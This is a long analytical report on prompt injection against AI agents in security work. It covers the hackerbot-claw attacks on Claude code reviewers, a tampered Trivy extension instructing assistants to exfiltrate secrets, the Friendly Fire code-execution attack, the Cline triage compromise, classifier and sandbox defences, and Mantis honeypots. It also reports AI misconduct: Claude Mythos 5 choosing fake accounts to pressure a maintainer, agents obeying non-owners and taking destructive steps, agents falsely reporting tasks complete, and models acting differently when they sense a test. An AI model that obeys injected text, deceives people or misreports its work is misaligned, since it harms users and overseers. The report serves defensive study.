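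Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A commercial model's provider sees the same attack commands whether the victim or the intruder submits them, so a filter that allowed every request about an intrusion would also help intruders. The incident began with models whose restrictions OpenAI had loosened, though OpenAI has not shown that its usual classifiers would have prevented it.

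Providers also face consequences when their filters let too much through. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak. Hugging Face's disclosure came about two weeks later. The timing may help explain why the filters were strict, but nobody has shown that this classifier caused the blocks.

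### Access for verified defenders

If the provider knows who is asking, it can relax a filter for a defender without relaxing it for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that work this way.

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. By May 2026 it had three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer classifier refusals for vetted defenders, and a more permissive version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. The middle level covers malware analysis, but OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing credentials and deploying malware. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the July incident.

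Anthropic's exception programme already existed when Hugging Face ran into refusals. By default, Anthropic blocked security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, but approved users could apply for an exception on Opus and Sonnet. The programme did not cover Fable, the other model that Hugging Face reportedly tried.

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic now aims to decide on these applications within two days. Alert triage needs no special approval. The list of models includes recent versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but still not Fable.

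Early applicants did not wait long. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval from Anthropic a few days after a filter blocked his work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports approval in three hours and says the original block was "the right call". Even three hours is a long time during a break-in, so a security team would have to apply in advance. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders who run their own models to have them vetted and ready before an incident.

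Before granting access, Anthropic checks applicants' identities and normally requires them to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse. Data retention removes one advantage Hugging Face found in running GLM 5.2 itself, which was that the live credentials in its log stayed on its own systems. Approval covers only work on a company's own systems, so companies that sell security products must apply separately for each product. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. Many packages pass through commercial scanners, which are subject to these product rules.

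Neither company says how many refusals its programme prevents, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused sometimes. Helton, by contrast, complained that the rule against writing ransomware under his approval looked more like a suggestion than a firm control.

The programmes may also do little about the Hades text. Both companies describe loosening their cybersecurity filters, but neither mentions changing those for biological or nuclear weapons. A paragraph about weapons at the top of a file could therefore still block the model's answer to a verified malware analyst, who would still need a harness that holds the file when that happens.

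## Have AI agents tried to persuade other agents, and did it work?

On 20 February 2026, someone opened an account called hackerbot-claw on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By 2 March it had attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and several others. Four of its attempts were text written for AI agents that reviewed or sorted contributions to a project, and all four failed.

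### Commands for software, text for models

Most of the campaign involved no persuasion. Many GitHub projects have workflows, small programs that GitHub runs automatically when someone proposes a change or leaves a comment. *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma's (2026) analysis for StepSecurity, explains how the account hid commands where a carelessly written workflow would run them. At a Microsoft project, the account proposed changing a single character and hid a command in the name of the branch (the separate line of work that holds a proposed change). The workflow inserted that name into one of its own commands, and the computer apparently ran both commands.

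As with SQL injection, the fix is to pass the outsider's text separately, here as a variable. The account's hidden commands worked against at least four projects, while its texts for AI models worked against none. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than it should, because the attacker made far more attempts with commands and ordinary software cannot detect that a branch name looks suspicious.

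### New instructions for a code reviewer

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review proposed changes automatically. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw proposed a change that replaced 109 lines of this file with instructions for Claude to add a note to the project's front page announcing a successful prompt injection, commit the note, and post a comment approving the proposal.

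The project's settings made this possible. Its workflow fetched the contributor's copy of the code, including the altered instructions, and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md as the "master project instructions". It also gave the review job permission to write to the project and let any GitHub user start a review. The software printed a security warning about this last setting but still ran. Sharma points out that none of Anthropic's official examples combines these settings.

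The harness presented the hostile text to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the project's own guidance, which gave it a more trusted position than a log line or a malware sample would have. The model still refused to follow it. Its review opened with a warning about the injection and described a trivial edit elsewhere in the proposal as cover to make the contribution look legitimate. It also warned that if the maintainers merged the file, every later Claude Code session on the project would load it.

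Twelve minutes later the account tried again, more subtly, by disguising the orders as routine review guidelines. Claude loaded the altered file together with five genuine instruction files, then read the proposed change. In its reasoning, which GitHub's job summary preserved, it identified the loaded instructions as the malicious version and decided to write an honest review. It posted an alert telling the maintainers not to merge. The review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls, and cost $0.39. Eilon Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), an analysis for the AI-security company Pillar Security, gives 82 seconds, but that figure is for the first attempt.

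Claude could see that an outsider had just deleted the project's documentation and replaced it with orders to the reviewer, because a proposed change shows the old text beside the new. Many defender agents lack this advantage. An agent reading a log, for example, usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

The workflow's tool limits would have prevented most of the damage if Claude had obeyed. They allowed it only four commands, for viewing a proposal, viewing its changes, listing issues and posting comments, so it could not have edited the front page or committed anything. It could still have posted the false approval, and a maintainer who trusted its comments depended on its judgement. Because the limits protected the code whatever Claude decided, Sharma understates their role in concluding that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign.

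### Two attempts at Datadog

Datadog had encountered the same account a day earlier. Its first defence was BewAIre, a system that checks pull requests with a language model. BewAIre gathers the changed code and some context, passes them through two model stages, and classifies the change as benign or malicious, with reasons. Malicious verdicts go to the security team.

A timeline from Hamsen and colleagues shows what this achieved. Hackerbot-claw opened a pull request against a Datadog code scanner at 05:26:25 UTC, with a command hidden in a filename. A vulnerable workflow ran the command 17 seconds later, but the command failed. BewAIre's alert arrived 16 seconds after that. Hackerbot-claw sent an improved version 18 minutes later. BewAIre flagged that one too, but this time the command worked, and within about two minutes the attacker had pushed a harmless commit to a new branch.

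BewAIre was right about both pull requests, but the workflow ran without waiting for its verdict. Ordinary restrictions contained the attack by keeping the attacker out of the project's main branch and release tags. Hamsen and colleagues also confirmed that no critical secrets were at risk. In this case BewAIre had to recognise a hidden command, and nothing in the pull requests seems to have been addressed to it.

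The attempts at persuasion came about two hours later, in two issues filed against Datadog's main monitoring program. A workflow there has Claude read each new issue and choose the team that should handle it. One issue contained instructions for Claude to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue in the project. The other contained instructions to add a line to the file that lists who is responsible for which code. Both included a request for a short story about hackerbot-claw, to go in the staff message generated from Claude's answer.

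The texts mentioned some of the defensive instructions Datadog had given Claude and told Claude to disregard them. The attacker had presumably read these instructions in the public project. Claude identified both issues as attempts to manipulate it and said it was following its original instructions.

Hamsen and colleagues add that a successful manipulation could not have exposed sensitive secrets, opened pull requests or put code into the project. They do not rule out the mass labelling, which would have been a nuisance. The line about responsibility for code would have given the attacker nothing, because the account it named did not exist.

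These four refusals are encouraging, but four attempts are too few to establish much. If each attempt independently had a one in five chance of success, all four would still fail about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The attempts also weren't really independent, because each target received two versions of much the same idea. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker allowed 100 tries would have a 21.7% chance of getting an injection past Claude Opus 4.6.

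The texts were also easy to spot. In the first one at ambient-code, the attacker asked for a false approval, which a serious intruder would want, but also for conspicuous vandalism. Datadog's two issues contained demands for stories about the attacker by name. An intruder who wanted only a "harmless" verdict would give a reviewer much less to notice.

Both settings are fairly close to a security team's work. Ambient-code's agent reviewed code from strangers, and Datadog's agent did triage, though of bug reports rather than security alerts. Each agent received a short, self-contained item with a clear task. Someone investigating a break-in would give an agent far more material, much of it hostile, and the agent might have no obvious point to check who wrote what.

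### Why the counts differ

Four analyses of the campaign differ on its size. Sharma, Eilon Cohen, and Hamsen and colleagues wrote one each. The fourth is *MegaGame10418*, by Boost Security, a company that monitors the software supply chain.

| Source | Repositories attacked | Pull requests | Projects where the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | At least 7 | 12 or more | 4, 5 or 6, in different passages |
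| Eilon Cohen | 6 | 14 | 3 confirmed, 2 unconfirmed |
| Boost Security | 8 | No total | No total |
| Hamsen and colleagues | 9 | 16, plus 2 issues | Confirmed for Datadog's own project |

Most of the differences come from what each analysis left out. Eilon Cohen omits RustPython, which the account attacked on 2 March. Adding the two pull requests the account opened there to his 14 gives the 16 that Hamsen and colleagues took from the account's activity log. Boost Security lists Sharma's seven repositories plus the Datadog repository that received the two issues. Hamsen and colleagues do not name the ninth repository.

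The number of projects where the attacker's code ran depends on the standard of proof. The evidence is good for four: the popular list awesome-go, the cloud project Akri, the vulnerability scanner Trivy and Datadog's code scanner. Eilon Cohen counts the Datadog case as unconfirmed, but Datadog confirms it. Microsoft's project is a probable fifth, because a step that should have taken milliseconds took over two and a half minutes. At RustPython the computer began to run the hidden command but could not decode it. Sharma gives totals of four, five and six without explaining why they differ. He may have counted the Microsoft and RustPython cases in some passages but not in others.

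Eilon Cohen also calls Claude's refusal at ambient-code the only control that stopped an attack as it happened. He treats the two Datadog issues as decoys, probably filed for reconnaissance. Datadog has since published the text of those issues, which was clearly meant to manipulate Claude, so Claude stopped the attacker's account at two projects.

### Was the attacker an AI agent?

Sharma writes that an era has begun in which AI agents attack other AI agents. That describes this campaign only if an agent wrote the texts, and the main evidence for this is the attacker's own profile. According to the profile, the account worked through an index of 47 kinds of vulnerability, checked what it found and then attacked, without help. Boost Security states that the attacker used OpenClaw but does not say how it knows.

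Eilon Cohen examined most closely whether the agent operated autonomously, but his article is inconsistent. In the summary, he calls it highly likely that the agent did. He later concludes that a person ran the operation, choosing the targets and making the strategic decisions, and used a language model to produce the attacks and handle the rapid retries.

The later passage is better supported. The case for autonomy rests mostly on speed. The account pushed a change 11 seconds after copying one project, and it probed another about once a minute. These timings show automation, but an ordinary script could produce them. Eilon Cohen himself thinks the 11-second change had been prepared beforehand. He also cites an 11-minute gap at awesome-go between the first sign that the account's code had run and a second version that stole an access token, but a person could easily have made that change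 in that time.

The evidence that a person was involved is stronger, though not conclusive. The account's profile page had its own update workflow, and ten of that workflow's 69 runs were triggered manually. Those ten runs fell into four sessions, at hours that would suit someone in the Americas. Shortly after the account attacked Trivy, the automatic updates slowed from every 30 minutes to every five hours, perhaps to attract less attention. A capable agent could also have done these things, but a person is a simpler explanation.

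There is therefore little evidence beyond the attacker's word for several widely repeated claims, including the name of the model, the absence of a human operator and the account's purpose as security research. After breaking into Trivy, the account announced that it had revoked a stolen access token to keep users safe. stephane-robert.info's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026) notes that the bot is the only source for this claim.

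None of this changes how Claude performed, since it received the same text whoever wrote it. The campaign's four texts are decent evidence that a defender's model can refuse hostile instructions, but much weaker evidence that an AI attacker will think of writing them.

### The prompt in the Trivy extension

In the same few days, someone also targeted AI assistants on developers' own computers by publishing tampered versions of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code on the OpenVSX marketplace. Eilon Cohen describes how the extension tried to start five AI coding assistants, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with settings meant to switch off their permission checks. It then gave them written instructions to collect passwords, keys and other sensitive data and send them out.

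The first version, 1.8.12, contained instructions that presented the theft as an official investigation and directed the assistants to use any channel they could find. The instructions in the second, 1.8.13, directed them to put the results in a new GitHub repository under the developer's own account. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that 1.8.12 contained code of this kind. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a record of malicious software packages, lists the extension as compromised and versions 1.8.11 and earlier as unaffected.

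Eilon Cohen found no confirmed victims. Researchers searched for public repositories with the name that version 1.8.13 specified and found none. The search is weak evidence about 1.8.12, which used other channels, and it would also miss a private repository. Cohen suggests that the assistants' permission systems or the attacker's choice of settings may have hindered the attack, but he calls this unconfirmed. Nobody has published a record of what an assistant did when it received either text.

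Eilon Cohen attributes the extension to hackerbot-claw. He says the bot stole an access token from Trivy and used it to publish the extension, all within 45 minutes in the early hours of 28 February. That order of events is impossible for the extension's first version, according to the timeline that Trivy's maintainers built from their audit logs, as relayed by stephane-robert.info. The table combines this timeline with Boost Security's findings.

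| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account named MegaGame10418 opens a pull request against Trivy and closes it a minute later |
| 27 February, 00:27 | Data reach the attacker's collection address for the last time, probably including the access token |
| 27 February, 05:12 | Hackerbot-claw's campaign begins |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Unauthorised use of the stolen token begins |
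| 27 February | Extension version 1.8.12 appears |
| 28 February, 03:17 | Hackerbot-claw opens a pull request against Trivy |
| 28 February | Extension version 1.8.13 appears |

Hackerbot-claw could still be responsible if the same person ran both accounts. One of Trivy's maintainers thought so at first, citing similarities in the audit logs. Aqua Security, which publishes Trivy, later disagreed. ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a site run by a researcher at the security company Wiz, quotes Aqua's post-mortem as finding that hackerbot-claw's software signature and behaviour differed from those in the other events. The site marks the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false.

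That verdict goes a little too far. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, also written for Boost Security, notes that Trivy's own service account created branches with the robot and lobster emojis that hackerbot-claw used as a signature. Sharma adds that the stolen token was used to deface the project's front page 19 minutes after hackerbot-claw's code ran there. Hackerbot-claw therefore very probably held the token at some point, though it may have exploited a vulnerability that someone else had already used.

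Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) links the February theft to the attacker who published poisoned releases of Trivy in March. The malware in those releases was labeled with the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group, though Aqua Security says the label could be a false flag. Nobody has shown who wrote the prompts in the extension. Version 1.8.12 should not be attributed to hackerbot-claw without better evidence, and the date alone is not enough to determine whether 1.8.13 was its work.

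The extension case is less like a security team's work than the attacks on Claude's reviews were. Software already running on the developer's machine started the assistants and gave them the text as their task, so they did not come across it while examining evidence. An intruder who can do that to a defender agent has already got past most of its protections.

### Agents that hold conversations

Claude had no continuing exchange with hackerbot-claw. An agent that holds conversations gives a manipulator more openings, because the manipulator can follow a refusal with another request. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six such agents over two weeks in February 2026.

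The researchers built the agents with OpenClaw and ran each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service where they could talk with their owners, other people and, in some cases, each other. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. All six had unrestricted shell access and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with them, often trying to break them.

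In one case, a researcher called Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the related email, but it had no tool to do so. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually suggested resetting its entire email account. It asked her twice to confirm, and she did both times. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without reliably verifying that the secret was gone.

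Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked the person who wanted the step taken. Confirmation protects an owner only if it comes from the owner. A defender agent would have the same problem if it asked for approval in a channel where an intruder could reply.

Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and in one case agents passed on defamatory claims. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted its report. Some of the attacks failed, but the researchers looked for examples of agent failures and did not measure how often they occur, so the results cannot be used to rank Claude against Kimi.

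This setting is very different from a security operations centre. The experiment did not follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. The agents were general assistants, and people prompted most of what they did. The closest parallel in a security team would be an agent that takes requests over the company's chat. An intruder with a stolen employee account could pressure that agent much as Natalie pressured Ash, but could not hold such a conversation with an agent that only reads logs.

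### A model that chose social engineering

In one incident, an AI model undoubtedly did the persuading. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It chose this approach without being told to deceive anyone.

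The fake accounts were aimed at a person, but the hidden bug-report text and the forged approval that Willison described were meant for other agents. They are better evidence than hackerbot-claw that an AI attacker will try to persuade other agents, because we don't have to rely on the attacker's own claim to be an AI. They do not show that such persuasion works, and the institute says no harm resulted.

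The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, even though it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

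The maintainer's job resembled Claude's at ambient-code, although no security team took part in the incident. Both had to decide whether to trust a stranger's code. Claude faced a single text in each review, while the maintainer faced several accounts that appeared to belong to different people who wanted the same thing. An AI reviewer that treated each account as an independent source could count one author's claim several times, which is the mistake Santos-Grueiro found in malware analysis.

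## Can a defending agent be turned against the system it protects?

In July 2026 two researchers reported that when they asked widely used coding agents to check a software library for security problems, the agents ran a program the researchers had planted in it. An agent that runs an attacker's file gives the attacker whatever access its operator gave the agent, whereas a scanner that wrongly classifies the file as harmless leaves its own machine untouched.

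### Friendly Fire

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf named the attack Friendly Fire and describe it in the *Exploit Brief*, published on 8 July by the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both were standard installations with an optional setting switched on (auto mode in Claude Code, auto-review in Codex) that lets the agent run commands without asking the user unless an AI check flags a command as too risky.

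The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a free library for looking up map coordinates. The files made running a hidden program look like an ordinary part of a security check. When the researchers asked the agents to test the library's security, the agents judged the program safe and ran it without asking for approval. Security engineers call this remote code execution. It is among the most serious outcomes of an attack because the intruder can then do most things the user's account can do.

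Milanov and Khlaaf designed the files for Sonnet 4.6, but the same files worked on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both models still ran the program. A human analyst would probably treat an unexplained program in a library as a reason to stop.

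Milanov and Khlaaf give no success rate in the brief, only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", so the demonstration shows that four models can fail in this way but not how often. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to steal anything or reach other machines. The Hacker News found no reports of real attackers using the attack.

Claude had refused hackerbot-claw's instructions five months earlier, but those were conspicuous and came from a stranger. Milanov and Khlaaf mention a similar case in which the maintainer of a testing library called jqwik added an instruction for AI agents to delete code, which Claude Code also caught. Milanov and Khlaaf's own files contained nothing so obvious. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library containing those files had any prompt injections, neither model found one.

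### Why the safety checks may have missed it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two defences. A probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. A classifier then evaluates riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the files the agent has read and the agent's explanations so that neither a hostile file nor a misled agent can persuade the classifier to approve an action.

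This design should work well when a command looks wrong by itself, such as one that sends passwords to an unknown website. In Friendly Fire the command probably looked right, since the user had asked for security testing and the agent ran something that resembled a security tool. Anthropic's default rules instruct the classifier to block code copied from outside projects, but also to trust the project the user is working in, which is usually the user's own code. When the user is reviewing a stranger's library, the trusted project is the code that might be malicious. This explanation is an inference, because Milanov and Khlaaf do not report the classifier's reasoning.

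Codex, by contrast, can confine commands to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer with limited access to files and the network. According to OpenAI, auto-review considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so the planted program may have run inside it, without review and with little access. The Hacker News says there was no sandbox in the way, but the brief does not give Codex's sandbox settings, which leaves some doubt about how serious the Codex result was.

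### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to triage new issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub. Claude could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger Claude by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt. When Khan tested hostile titles on his own copy of the project, Claude ran the planted command every time.

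The triage job could read the code and edit issues, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An intruder who could run commands in the triage job could plant files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The nightly job's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

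Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. He tried several more times to reach the company, without success, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour, but someone else had already found the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used archived GitHub records to trace an issue with a hostile title. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. The title resembled those in Khan's test copy, which had been publicly visible.

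The records that Bargury recovered do not include Claude's session, so they do not prove that this title led to the theft, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Cline's nightly jobs began failing in an unusual way three days later, and on 10 February someone emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and the company assured him that it had replaced all the credentials.

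Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. That version remained the official release for about eight hours. OpenClaw is not malware, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News considered the overall impact low. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter making a point, but a criminal with the same token could have sent Cline's users a password stealer.

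Cline's agent, like Datadog's, sorted bug reports rather than security alerts, but this is the best-documented case in which text written for an AI agent appears to have led to a real theft. The text was only the first step, and the intruder also needed the shared cache and the failure to revoke the token, both ordinary security mistakes.

### Microsoft's finding

Cline had used Claude Code's GitHub action, an Anthropic component that runs Claude inside a project's automated jobs. Anthropic had the component run shell commands in a sandbox without the job's secrets, but Microsoft found that the tool for reading files ran outside this sandbox. In a laboratory test, hostile text of a kind an outsider could put in a GitHub issue led Claude to read the job's Anthropic key and reveal it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise.

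Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by blocking access to the system files that expose such secrets. Microsoft describes no theft by this route. Its researchers began investigating after seeing real attempts to manipulate AI agents in public projects. In one attempt, on a copy of a public project, an agent added hidden malicious code to a documentation page and proposed the change. The researchers think the attacker was using the copy to test what would work.

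A security researcher known as RyotaK had already found other ways into the same component. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) explains in *Claude Code Action Hijack* that the component trusted any account whose name marked it as a bot, and anyone can create such an account. Anthropic fixed this within four days of RyotaK's report in January and later added other protections, including one that removed secrets from the commands' environment. The file-reading flaw that Microsoft found bypassed this last protection.

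RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. Anthropic's example of a triage job, like Cline's job, let any GitHub user start it, although Anthropic described that setting as risky in its security documentation.

### What the fixes changed

| Case | What the agent could read | Secrets within reach | What it could do | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
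| Friendly Fire | An untrusted library | Whatever the user's account could open; the test took nothing | Run commands that the safety checks allowed | No specific fix announced |
| Cline | Issues from any GitHub user | An Anthropic key directly; publishing credentials through the cache | Run commands, edit files, browse the web | Removed the agent, took the cache out of publishing jobs and replaced credentials, one of them late |
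| Claude Code's GitHub action | Issues, comments and proposed changes, plus system files | An Anthropic key and possibly others | Depended on the project; could include posting comments or fetching web pages | Blocked the reading of certain system files |

Neither fix made Claude less likely to be misled by hostile text. Anthropic's narrower fix still let an agent read a stranger's issue and post a reply, but stopped it from fetching the key by that route. Cline stopped using automated triage altogether and, according to a copy of its advisory published by GitLab, also changed how it publishes to npm so that releases carry proof of where they were built.

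Friendly Fire is harder to fix by removing access, because people who test software often need to run it. An agent that sorts bug reports rarely needs a shell, whereas one that looks for security holes can find many of them by reading the code but may have to run it to confirm that a hole is real.

### Are such agents unfit for security work?

The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It argues that language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions and that no model update will change this. It adds that sandboxes have vulnerabilities and that human approval does not make up for them.

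The brief's resulting rule is that an agent should not read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code, can reach security-critical systems, or produces output that informs security-critical decisions. Microsoft recommends a looser rule, under which an agent may have at most two of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that runs malware on a sealed machine with no secrets would pass Microsoft's rule but fail AI Now's. An alert-triage agent that has no access to secrets and can only close alerts would also pass Microsoft's rule, but it would fail AI Now's because its verdicts inform security decisions.

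Friendly Fire is good evidence for the first condition when the machine holds anything valuable. A team that lets an agent approve its own commands on such a machine should not use it to examine a stranger's code. The demonstration is not direct evidence about agents that only read and report. Those agents can still reach false verdicts, as the tests on malware and logs showed, but a team can check a verdict before acting on it.

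The claim about model updates has partial support. One set of files worked on four models from two companies, so moving to a newer model was no defence by itself that July. This is far from proof that training can never help. Later results are more favourable to Anthropic, at least on other kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. None succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex's auto-review.

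Sonnet 5 got a perfect score in one study and failed in the other. Different attacks are a likelier explanation than an update to Claude Code, though the Trajectory Labs test did use a slightly newer version. Trajectory Labs tested for harms such as data theft, fraud and phishing, with attacks tuned against an older Claude model. Anthropic does not say that any scenario involved a security review of untrusted code, so the perfect score offers little reassurance about that task.

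Neither developer seems to have answered Friendly Fire directly. ITPro asked both for comment and received no response before it published. The attack fell outside both companies' rules for reporting vulnerabilities, but Milanov and Khlaaf told them about it anyway. A month later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on its individual and team plans.

### Does human approval help?

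Milanov and Khlaaf reject the obvious remedy of having a person approve every command. They argue that constant approval defeats the purpose of automation, that people stop paying attention after many requests, and that users without security training would not recognise the danger. They did not test these claims but rely on earlier research, including a review of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

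The best evidence for their view comes from Anthropic, which used it to argue for auto mode. In the study it describes, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, though most of those are presumably harmless.

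Anthropic and AI Now therefore agree that people approve almost everything, but Anthropic concludes that a classifier should take over, while AI Now concludes that the agent should not be there. The study has weaknesses as evidence for either conclusion. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a live system. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while the one in Friendly Fire looked routine. Human reviewers might do even worse with a command like that, but the 89% would not apply to it either.

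People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those plan rejections must be about quality rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that a person who approves one plan for a security review might notice "run the project's own script" more readily than someone clicking through a hundred commands. Milanov and Khlaaf's argument is strong against having people approve every command, but much weaker against having them approve a few important steps.

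Anthropic also does not claim that its classifier can replace a careful person, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its March description of auto mode, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted.

OpenAI's case for auto-review is similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a middle way between frequent human approval and no oversight. OpenAI says auto-review interrupts people about 200 times less often than manual approval and accepts around 99% of the requests it reviews. That acceptance rate is close to the rate at which Claude Code's users approve commands, and neither rate is good evidence that the right requests are being stopped.

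### The case for restricting the agent

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that a model update cannot solve the problem but disagrees that the problem rules out using AI in defence. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the fault lies in giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. Cline's triage agent also mostly fits this description, but it had no classifier and could reach the most sensitive secrets only indirectly.

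In *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, Vaughan (2026) applies the same reasoning to Codex. He says Codex's default settings confine commands to the project's folder, block network access and make it ask the user before acting, so a planted program might still run but could not send anything out. He bases this on OpenAI's documentation and does not report trying the attack.

Vaughan also suggests a fixed rule, enforced by ordinary software, that stops an agent from running scripts found in the project under review. Persuasive text can't override such a rule, but the rule has to cover the right cases. He says his would block the attack entirely, but his example matches only certain types of script. In some of Milanov and Khlaaf's runs, the agent skipped the script and started the hidden program directly, which his rule would have allowed.

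Milanov and Khlaaf answer the case for sandboxes by citing two flaws found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Two weeks after their brief, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported similar weaknesses in several leading products. One risk is that software outside the sandbox trusts files the agent has written inside it.

These flaws are a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, especially in a power station or a defence ministry, whose attackers have the resources to look for a second flaw. But Friendly Fire did not include a sandbox escape, so it does not show that restricted agents fail. An intruder who gets a program to run on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access would need to exploit another flaw to gain much. The program could still tamper with the agent's findings, so a clean report from such a machine does not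 prove that the code is safe.

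## Can defenders mislead an attacking agent?

Since 2024, researchers have stalled attacker agents, diverted them to worthless targets and even broken into the computers they run on, using the text that a defender's machines send back. Most laboratory results favour the defender, though few of the agents tested were warned that they might be tricked.

### The first designs

Security teams used decoys long before AI agents existed. A honeypot is a fake computer or service with no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. A canary is a smaller decoy, such as a false password, that raises an alert when someone uses it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) also uses the honeypot to feed text to the intruder's agent.

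Mantis, a defensive system, runs decoys alongside a machine's real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in and a login page with an obvious SQL flaw. Once an agent has broken into a decoy, Mantis adds hostile text to the next reply, hidden from any person viewing it. Waiting for the break-in keeps the text away from most honest visitors. Its developers also found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress towards their goal.

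Mantis has a passive and an active mode. In the passive mode, the text draws the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, with long replies that raise the attacker's bill for using the model. In the active mode, it leads the agent to open a connection that lets the defender control the attacker's computer. Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the attack failed and the sabotage worked. They report success rates above 95% against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, all of which are now old.

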